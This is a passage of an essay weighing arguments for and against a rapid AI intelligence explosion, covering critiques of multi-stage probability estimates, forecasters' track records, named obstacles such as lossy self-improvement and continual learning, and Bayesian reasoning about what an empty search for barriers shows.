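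Their target is also much more demanding than a takeoff, because it includes cheap robots for physical work, which AI doesn't need to become far better than humans at research.

Critics have three main complaints about the method. One is that the steps are correlated. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* observed that low running costs and massive chip production tend to go together, which makes the joint probability higher than the product of separate estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each of their numbers already assumes success in the earlier steps.

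That answers the complaint in principle, but it is hard to do in practice. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people who imagine four successes don't change their minds nearly as much as people who see them happen.

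Another complaint is that several routes may lead to the same result. If new algorithms need very little computing power, for example, nobody has to expand chip production greatly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they chose steps general enough to cover different routes. But their later steps depend heavily on timing. A war that delays AI by three years matters only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last three years before the deadline. Someone who expects AI in 2032 should therefore be more confident that no war, pandemic or depression will push it past the deadline, which raises all three estimates together.

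Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities, so their estimates for single steps move towards 50%. If ten steps each have a 95% chance and a cautious forecaster puts them all at 85%, the product falls from 60% to 20%. A sceptic can lower it further by adding steps.

But the evidence that people underestimate such products is thin. In a 1974 passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people usually overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of one and don't adjust far enough. Jeff Kaufman, whose own use of the method Yudkowsky had criticised, found only a few examples of people using it and wanted more before calling it unreliable. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting tournament had used it all the time. Both tendencies could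 be real, since people may overestimate a product when they guess it directly and underestimate it when they multiply cautious estimates of its parts.

The argument that the known obstacles have been answered also depends on every one of its steps being right. If there are ten obstacles, and each answer is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Someone could therefore be nearly sure of each answer and still have to allow about a 40% chance that at least one obstacle is a barrier.

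All three complaints apply here too. If the answers are correlated, they are more likely to all be right. If AI can take another route around an obstacle, one wrong answer may not matter. And if people say 95% only because 99% sounds arrogant, the chance of a barrier among the ten is about 10% rather than 40%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this last error, in which a small overestimate of each danger on a long list becomes a large overestimate of the chance that at least one is real. The calculation is still useful for showing how sure one has to be of each answer, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 95% or 99%, and it covers only named obstacles.

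### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

Erdil made his doubts testable by describing his median forecast. AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in about five years. In ten years, a single AI laboratory might have annual revenue of around $30 billion. By then AI would help engineers a lot but could not do everything they do, and the industry would be "valuable but not economically transformative".

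The first two things happened much sooner. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, twenty months after the dialogue. A year later, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had got perfect scores. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. The growth rates in that report imply about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, so a laboratory passed Erdil's ten-year figure in about three years.

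By spring 2025, Erdil had already noticed that his forecasts were too pessimistic about both mathematics and revenue, as he told Barnett in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. The revenue error mattered more to him, because revenue is a better sign than contest results of how useful AI is across the economy. He had expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got bigger. He shortened his timeline for remote work from 40 years to 30.

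He didn't shorten it further because AI was improving much more slowly at carrying out plans and adapting them when something went wrong. His example was Claude playing *Pokémon*. The model had been trained on many written guides to the game, but it took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave.

Matthew Barnett, a colleague with shorter timelines, asked Erdil why he didn't "just update all the way". A forecaster who can tell that the next revision will probably be in the same direction as the last should already have changed the forecast. Erdil answered that he hadn't made enough revisions to be sure of a pattern.

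He has since revised his forecast by much more. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026, when he had moved to Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040. His earlier medians for remote work had been in the 2060s and then around 2055, and full automation is, if anything, harder. He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year. If he is right, little will remain of the weakness that *Pokémon* seemed to reveal.

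That is a poor record for his median world but a better one for his view as a whole, because he had always given Davidson's model a 50% chance of being right. He has moved towards that model as events have matched it. The other forecasters were also surprised. Cotra later wrote that AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected, but that she had again overestimated how much people other than programmers would use them.

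These results are mostly about how fast AI approaches human level, and they are weaker evidence about what happens once AI does its own research. On that question, Erdil now gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence four times as likely if such an explosion is coming than if it isn't would move Erdil from about 20% to about 50%. Patel notes that both consider the difference fairly small and think either number calls for a serious plan.

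Erdil's reason has also become more specific. An explosion without many more chips would require better AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use the same computing power, through many tenfold improvements. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that the improvements would continue that long.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Anyone can say that a forecast has missed something. In 2023 a sceptic could have said it about the prediction that AI would soon win a gold medal in mathematics, and it would have sounded as reasonable as it does now about an intelligence explosion. If the doubt applies equally to every forecast, it gives no reason to reject any particular one.

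The argument also leaves the length of the delay open. Kokotajlo pressed Erdil on this in 2023, when Erdil expected decades of ordinary engineering after 2030: "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil replied that his numbers were mostly betting odds based on intuition. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years, and one in five that it would take more than 175, but he found it hard to believe that 300 years of better hardware and software wouldn't be enough. Erdil was honest about this, but he conceded most of Kokotajlo's point. Suspecting an unnamed obstacle is a good reason to be less sure of a date, but it doesn't by itself justify preferring a particular later one.

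The best reply is to treat the suspicion as a probability and update it on the evidence. Suppose someone starts, as Erdil did, with a 50% chance that the leading model is right, and that early success in mathematics and rapid revenue growth are three times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. After seeing both, they should raise that chance to 75%. A person who still says 50% after a run of such successes is using the unnamed obstacle as an excuse. Erdil meets this standard reasonably well. In 2023 he agreed that he would change his mind substantially if an AI could learn an unfamiliar type of video game in about an hour of play.

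The allowance for unidentified obstacles should also depend on how far a forecast goes beyond what people have observed. It can be small for a forecast that next year's AI will handle tasks twice as long as this year's, since that has happened many times. It should be larger for a forecast that AI will make ten years of progress in six months, because nobody has seen AI research speed up by anything like that much. A forecast that AI will take over most research but progress will continue at its old pace also needs an allowance, because nobody has seen that either.

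## The case that a particular obstacle is already visible

People who name a specific obstacle take more of a risk than people who merely suspect one, because others can check what they say. François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, took that risk in 2017 with an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

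### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He said that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild can't later learn to speak, and that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that a better brain in the same environment wouldn't achieve much more, and that producing better AI takes a whole civilisation working over a long time.

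He also argued that self-improvement is ordinary. Good robots help make better robots, and invested money earns more money. He thought these processes don't grow explosively, because when one part speeds up, other parts become bottlenecks. Science is perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and he thought it had progressed at a roughly linear pace, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

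Yudkowsky's most useful reply, which applies to many arguments of this kind, is to ask whether the same reasoning would have shown that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the smartest of them doesn't build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. An argument that would have given the wrong answer about humans is missing a step, even if its conclusion about AI is right. The point about IQ fails this test. Einstein's brain had much the same size and design as anyone else's, so his life tells us little about what a mind could do with 100 times as much brain or 10,000 times the speed.

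Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some methods work better there than others. His example is a rule for predicting coin flips that, after M heads and N tails, puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule gains nothing and loses little on a fair coin, but its estimates approach the true odds for any unfair one. A person is more general still and can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while the rule only estimates that about a third of the flips will be heads. The theorem gives no reason to think that people are as general as a mind can get.

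Chollet also mistook an obstacle for a barrier. He showed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, then reasoned as though it needed a great deal. But DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself for three days.

Yudkowsky's answer on growth is less complete. He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but exponential growth needn't be an explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, which he blamed on human bureaucracy without arguing the point at length. He allowed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, their progress might speed up only 50 times,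 though he still considered that a lot.

He wrote in his reply that an explosion might be impossible for some other reason, and that he was judging only the reasons Chollet had given. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of a barrier, raises that to 60% after reading Chollet, and then finds that the arguments don't work. The reader should go back to about 40%, not down to 10%, because a bad argument for a barrier is hardly evidence that there isn't one.

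Chollet predicted that future AIs would be no more able than any individual person to develop AI greater than themselves. If he was right, there will never be an intelligence explosion. An AI that designed a clearly better successor mostly by itself would refute his prediction.

AlphaGo Zero is a very favourable example for Yudkowsky, though, because a computer can play millions of games of Go against itself and reliably determine who won each one. Much of the current argument is about which other kinds of work can be practised at that scale and scored that reliably.

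### A speed limit from the outside world

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI agent that books travel, for example, will meet strange cases, such as a hotel that lists the wrong dates, and has to learn from getting them wrong. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations, which takes time, and that customers may not want to use the agent until it works.

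The limit matters most where mistakes do more harm. Narayanan used this to explain why AI tools that write research reports were already more useful than shopping agents. Users can skip a bad paragraph in a report, but they lose money when an agent makes a bad purchase.

Cotra questioned whether each job really needs so much data. An AI company could train a system on games, code and simulations until it becomes good at learning new things. The system might then need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million. A firm supplying 1,000 examples a day could provide them in ten days instead of 27 years. She also suspected that agents were unreliable mainly because they lacked one or two skills, such as noticing their own errors. Narayanan accepted that the gap might close quickly but thought it unlikely.

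He was unusually clear about what would change his mind:

- Skills learned in games transfer well to open-ended tasks, or someone builds a truly convincing simulation of such tasks.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- By 2026, there is a general assistant that can send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it.
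- Records from inside AI companies show AI working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

Events have moved some way towards the last of these. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But leading research tasks is not the same as running a team's budget, and the figures didn't change Narayanan's mind when Anthropic published them. He wrote that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that even automating the whole process wouldn't necessarily make progress faster, let alone cause an explosion. He cited programming as a precedent, since many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately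 faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the hard-to-define work in between.

In 2025 he described a different obstacle, the time it takes to learn from the real world. Now he stresses the people who remain in the process. He thinks it is good that they remain, because it keeps humans in control, and he suggests regulating any process of AI improvement that leaves them out. But if only regulation or companies' own caution keeps people in the process, this bottleneck is partly a choice and not a limit on what AI can do, though it might hold for a long time.

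The original speed limit would mostly slow AI's effects on the world. AI companies do most of their research on their own computers, where a failed experiment wastes computing power but doesn't harm customers. Cotra feared that companies would concentrate on using AI to improve AI, and turn to the rest of the economy only when they had a far more capable system. Narayanan doubted this because he thinks AI has to learn much of what it needs from being used. But he also predicted that AI would affect the rest of the economy gradually, whatever happened inside the companies. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* likewise summarises the essay as predicting that AI would spread about as fast as electricity or the internet did, "even if recursive self-improvement occurs".

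### Losses inside the AI companies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the friction is in AI research itself. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but argues in the newsletter's *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that each round of improvement loses too much for a fast takeoff.

Some of the loss comes from how researchers measure progress. An AI agent can work all night to lower a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and the best researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software that was supposed to design better models automatically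 but never changed his job.

Running many agents at once causes further losses. Lambert finds that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40. In an eight-hour day, a researcher can give two hours of attention to each of four agents, twelve minutes to each of 40, or 72 seconds to each of 400. The agents are also so alike that they tend to come up with the same ideas. People will still decide who gets the computing power, though Lambert considers this a smaller source of friction.

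One reply is that AI could supervise the agents too. Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same problem, but he gives little evidence for it. Lambert (2026) acknowledges in *Where I stand on RSI* that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running thousands of agents at once, and that the agents were working "fairly productively". This doesn't show how much the last thousand agents added, but it suggests that the limits of one person's attention are a poor guide to how many agents a company can use.

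Lambert now expects more from AI but has kept his conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He argued in March that such a change requires someone to discover a new approach, comparable to the discovery that models do better when they reason at length before answering. If AI agents found the next such approach themselves, he would lose his main reason for doubting a takeoff. That is the clearest test his argument allows, though he doesn't offer it as a formal one.

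His argument supports a delay better than a permanent barrier, since he expects the period of lossy improvement to last "a few years". He also thinks AI could be able to replace most remote workers during that time. His prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is harder to check, because it depends on how progress is measured. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles at a steady rate, from one hour to two, four and eight, progress is exponential in hours but linear in doublings.

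### Naam's curves

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

If a 10% improvement in AI led to a further 2%, the gains would soon die out. The feedback loop would sustain itself only if each 10% led to another 10%, five times as much. Naam thinks AI would face these diminishing returns even if it did all the research itself.

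He bases his estimate on curves fitted to past progress. They suggest that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and that impressive gains on tests bring much smaller gains in real research.

But the shape of a curve depends on what its axes measure. If AI scores 100, 110 and 120 points on a test as its computing power goes from 1 unit to 10 to 100, returns in points per unit of computing power are falling steeply. If every ten points also make AI twenty times as productive at research, though, its research output grows faster than its computing power, and the same three systems show increasing returns. The horizontal axis matters too, because progress that is steady from year to year can still look poor when plotted against spending, which has grown so quickly.

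An intelligence explosion depends on how much a better AI speeds up the search for the next one. A test score may badly overstate or understate that speedup. So the objection makes "5 to 10 times" much less certain than it sounds, though it doesn't show that the feedback loop is strong enough for an explosion. Naam partly agrees, writing that he could be wrong, that forecasters have often underestimated AI, and that the subject needs better data.

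METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the pace of a year before. This is evidence against Naam's earlier argument that there were no signs of acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI. It would also count against Chollet's claim that human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. But the estimate is uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic had METR's most useful evidence redacted.

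Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic's researchers may also have sped up because they had more computing power for experiments. One doubling can happen even in a loop too weak to sustain itself. Refuting Naam would require AI to keep producing improvements at least as large as the previous ones, without people adding ever more resources.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (October 2026), Naam added that running more agents makes AI faster but does much less to help it solve harder problems. If an AI solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 44 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success, but if it has no chance of solving the problem, even a million attempts won't help. This supports Lambert's point about agents that think alike. However, Naam is discussing copies of today's models, and in an intelligence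 explosion the models would improve too. If many fast agents found even one important improvement, the next copies would start out more capable.

If diminishing returns are as steep as Naam thinks, they would prevent a sudden takeoff in the near future, but not rapid change. He expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, thinks the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion. Naam intends to keep updating his conclusion as the measurements change.

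### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued both for an obstacle and for a way around it. In 2025 he thought the main problem was that models don't learn on the job. A new employee gets better over months by making mistakes and hearing what the boss prefers. A model can use the information in its current conversation, but it doesn't build up experience this way. Patel thought AI couldn't replace most office workers without this ability, known as continual learning.

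Patel thought the lack of continual learning could delay a takeoff, but that solving the problem could then make the takeoff faster. As he explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), copies of an AI that could learn continually could pool what they learned in different jobs. If 100,000 copies each worked for a day, the system would gain more than 270 years of experience. He thought such an AI might quickly become superintelligent in practice without any further improvement to its algorithms. He didn't expect a sudden start, though, because companies would release early versions that worked badly.

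The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical about many of the details, but Patel still held much the same view that December. AI companies were spending heavily to train models on tasks with checkable answers. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this approach would be "doomed" if AI were really close to learning like a human, because an AI that could learn a skill at work wouldn't need a company to teach it that skill in advance. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

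In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Nobody had solved continual learning in the meantime. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models are held back by their lack of basic learning abilities and are worse than humans at almost everything. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, but can't be his video editor. He has, however, changed his view on whether AI needs to learn like a person before it can do AI research.

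Mathematics persuaded him that it may not. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without those abilities.

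He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. An AI that tests thousands of ideas could therefore be very valuable, and it might find a way for models to keep learning. In 2025 Patel took training on checkable tasks as a sign that human-like learning was far away, but he now sees such training as a way to achieve it.

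The weakest part of this argument is the claim that researchers can check progress in AI almost as easily as they can check a proof. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that much of the work is deciding what to measure and stopping models from cheating on those measures. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's error on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods invented for one purpose often help with others. For example, researchers originally designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for translation.

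Lambert's objection applies to the first of these measures, because a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The video game is a better measure. If an AI mastered new games as quickly as a person does, it would have at least some of the learning ability that Patel found missing.

AI might still have trouble learning from the wider world. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared the data and model designs researchers used from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text more carefully and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That supports Patel's view for general text, but it is weaker evidence about jobs whose details nobody has written down.

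Tadepalli points out that many people with longer timelines make this objection. They accept that AI may become superhuman at AI research, but expect it to need data from other fields before it can beat the experts there. METR studied only research at Anthropic, so its report can't settle that question. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. If the objection is right, Narayanan's speed limit would still apply after AI had learned to do AI research, and could delay general superintelligence even while AI research moved very fast.

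Patel's forecast should help decide between these views. He expects that soon after a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8 takes over AI research, a single year will bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If AI has done most AI research for a year or two and still can't learn to edit his videos, the obstacle he named in 2025 will have been more serious than he now thinks.

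## When failing to find an obstacle is evidence that there is none

A reader who accepts the answers to the known obstacles, and isn't persuaded by Chollet, Lambert or Naam, is left with a search that has found no barrier. How reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. Someone who glances at the kitchen table and doesn't see their keys has learned very little about whether the keys are in the house, but they learn a lot if they also empty every drawer and coat pocket and still find nothing.

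### How much an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Let p be the probability of a barrier before anyone looks. Let d be the search power, which is the probability that the search would find a barrier if there were one. The search can come up empty in two ways. There may be a barrier that the searchers miss, which has a probability of p(1 − d), or there may be no barrier at all, which has a probability of 1 − p. To get the probability of a barrier after an empty search, divide the probability of a missed barrier by the sum of the two:

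p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The rule is easier to use with odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds of a barrier by 1 − d. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. If the search had a power of 60%, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29%. The table gives the result for three starting points:

| Probability of a barrier before the search | After an empty search with d = 10% | With d = 60% | With d = 90% |
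|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 62% | 29% |

Two people who both start at 50% can therefore end up at 47% and 9% after hearing about the same empty search, because one thinks it was casual and the other thinks it was thorough. Starting points matter too. Someone who starts at 80% and trusts the search a lot ends up at 29%, the same as someone who starts at 50% and trusts it moderately. But it is hard to argue anyone out of a starting point, while there are facts about how good a search was, so the useful arguments between the two sides are mostly about d, the quality of the search.

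High confidence that no barrier exists requires a search that would very probably have found one. To lower the probability of a barrier from 50% to 1%, the search's chance of finding a barrier that exists, d, has to be about 99%. Anyone who says there is almost certainly no barrier, only because nobody has found one, is claiming that the search would have missed only about one barrier in a hundred.

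Every search for obstacles to AI has found some. Sandberg's list and the one by Genewein and colleagues have seven each. But the more confident searchers found none that they judged large enough to be a barrier. They could have missed a barrier by not thinking of it or by underestimating it. If they had an 80% chance of thinking of it and then a 75% chance of recognising its size, their chance of finding it (the search power) was 60%. Making the list longer improves only the chance of thinking of it. Obstacles that become a barrier only in combination are even harder to find, because seven obstacles make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and few people have checked them.

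### Arguments from ignorance

Since John Locke, logic textbooks have treated "nobody has shown otherwise" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) argues that "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" can be a good one if someone has run proper trials. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the bad textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends this approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, and argues that their strength also depends on their content.

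Their account of a drug trial uses two measures. Sensitivity, which is the same as search power, is the chance that the trial detects a harmful effect if the drug has one. Selectivity is the chance that it finds nothing if the drug is harmless. The simple formula assumes that selectivity is 100%, but people who look for barriers sometimes announce one that isn't there. If a search has a power of 60% and a 30% chance of a false alarm when there is no barrier, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a barrier by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Someone who starts at 50% should then drop to 36%, not the 29% that the simple formula gives. If a search is as likely to report a barrier when there is none as when there is one, finding nothing should not change the estimate.

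Hahn and colleagues also discuss how complete the searched record is, which philosophers call epistemic closure. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic is asked whether Smith is coming, and answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If everyone has replied to the invitation, then Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, the answer isn't evidence either way. A train timetable is close to complete, so a passenger who doesn't see Hatfield among the stops can conclude that the train doesn't stop there.

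People seem to reason this way without training. Psychologists asked 72 students to judge arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. The students always found missing information less convincing than a direct statement, but how much less depended on the kind of record.

None of this research was about AI, so applying it to AI requires judging what kind of record the literature on obstacles is. That literature is much more like a newspaper archive than a timetable, because nobody is responsible for keeping a complete list, and an obstacle gets into print only if someone notices it, finds it interesting and is free to write about it.

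The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, contrary to the motto Donald Rumsfeld used about the weapons that United Nations inspectors had failed to find in Iraq. If bear tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then anyone who looks and sees no tracks has to lower their estimate of the chance of a visit at least a little, unless they were already certain of it. The philosopher Elliott Sober had used a similar framework for gaps in the fossil record.

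Stephens adds conditions, two of which matter for AI. First, somebody has to have looked. A person who never leaves the cabin will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Second, one has to take all the relevant knowledge into account. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, seeing none is not evidence that no bear came. Outsiders who judge AI progress from what companies publish are in a similar position if the companies keep signs of trouble to themselves. Anthropic had METR's most useful evidence redacted, so the public record of the company's pace is incomplete, whichever conclusion the missing evidence would support.

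As Stephens points out, the argument shows that the probability should fall, but not by how much. Failing to find a barrier is therefore some evidence that there is none, provided that people made a real attempt, but anyone who says that it settles the matter has to defend a value of d close to 100%.

### What makes a search strong or weak

A company about to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing has a strong reason to look for barriers, because it will lose much of that money if one is in the way. Its researchers also see failed experiments that nobody outside hears about. But the company wants investors to believe that progress will continue, so it would sound confident whether or not it had found a barrier. Its private search may be quite powerful while its public statements are almost worthless as evidence.

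Wanting to find no obstacles probably does more harm when people judge the size of an obstacle than when they list obstacles. It is easier to write "chips may run short" on a list than to conclude that the shortage will ruin a plan one has spent years on. Critics have motives too, and someone known as a sceptic may call a small obstacle a barrier, which makes false alarms more common.

Engineering failures suggest that skill and close knowledge of a project aren't enough when a problem appears only at full scale. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) collects cases of this kind. According to a congressional committee, the engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. The dam collapsed in 1976. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment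 would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. In the last two cases, engineers could have inspected each part separately and found nothing wrong.

These disasters were picked after they happened, so they can't show how often searches fail. The psychologists also report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills. That figure doesn't measure how reliably engineers find fatal flaws either, because most of the 299 dams that survive may have had none to find.

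An obstacle to an intelligence explosion could easily appear only at full scale. Nobody has yet run an AI company in which AI does nearly all the research, just as nobody had filled the Teton reservoir before its dam failed in 1976. Such a company might get stuck because its agents all make the same mistakes, or because nobody can tell good results from bad ones quickly enough, and small trials may give no warning of either problem, however many are run.

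The best way to estimate search power is probably from a track record. One could list the serious obstacles that AI projects have hit in the past decade and count how many someone had described beforehand. If people had foreseen six out of ten, 60% would be a reasonable first guess for d. The count would need care, since vague warnings look more accurate in hindsight. It would also leave out obstacles that people foresaw and avoided, which would make d look too low.

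Another method is to compare separate searches. If one proofreader finds 20 errors in a text and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, then the second found half of the first one's errors. If the second also found half of all the errors, the text contains about 30, and the two have missed about 5. Lists of obstacles don't allow such a precise estimate, because their entries vary so much in breadth and because later authors have read the earlier lists. That reading increases the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

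### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a close relative of this problem. Physicists sometimes trust a theory that they can't yet test, partly because nobody has found another that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that this can be reasonable. Their theorem concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations. It says that the failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate, given five assumptions:

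1. Once one knows how many alternatives exist, hearing that nobody has found one gives no further reason to trust or doubt the theory.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for scientists to solve.
3. Having more alternatives never makes an empty search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the existing theory is adequate.
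5. The number of alternatives makes a real difference in at least one case. That is, there are two numbers, both possible, such that the larger one makes the theory less likely to be adequate and, for some level of difficulty, makes an empty search less likely.

The proof compares possible numbers of alternatives two at a time. For each pair, it takes how much likelier the theory is to be adequate with the smaller number than with the larger, and multiplies this by how much likelier an empty search is. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that neither difference is negative, and assumption 5 makes at least one product positive. The sum of the products is therefore positive, which means that the theory is more likely to be adequate if the search is empty than if it isn't.

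For example, suppose a theory has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability. The theory has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20% chance if there are five, so its initial chance of being adequate is 55%. Scientists who search for alternatives are certain to find none if none exist, and have a 40% chance of finding none if there are five. If they find none, the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 50% to about 71%, and the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 55% to 70%.

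The theorem also holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one isn't certain that there are. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical data. That objection matters less for AI, where hardly anyone doubts that a thorough search for problems is some evidence.

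Dawid and colleagues don't discuss AI. To apply their theorem to it, we replace the theory with the claim "AI will take off rapidly" and the alternatives with barriers. Most of the assumptions carry over well. More barriers would make it easier to find at least one, and would certainly not make a rapid takeoff more likely.

The second assumption is doubtful because a field that is harder to understand may well contain more barriers. But *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need it. The first assumption could also fail. If investors hear that nobody has found a barrier and spend more on AI, the failure to find one itself makes a rapid takeoff more likely.

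In their example from physics, particle physicists were confident from the 1980s that some version of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass, would turn out to be right, because nobody could find another explanation for the data. They weren't confident in any particular version. This suggests that a failed search for barriers would support the claim that AI will reach a rapid takeoff by some path much more strongly than it would support a particular path or date.

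### When the search was harder than it looked

The theorem doesn't guarantee strong support, and Dawid and colleagues explain why the support may be weak. Scientists may have failed to find an alternative because there is none, or because the problem is too hard for them. Failing to find one raises the probability of both explanations, possibly the second more than the first.

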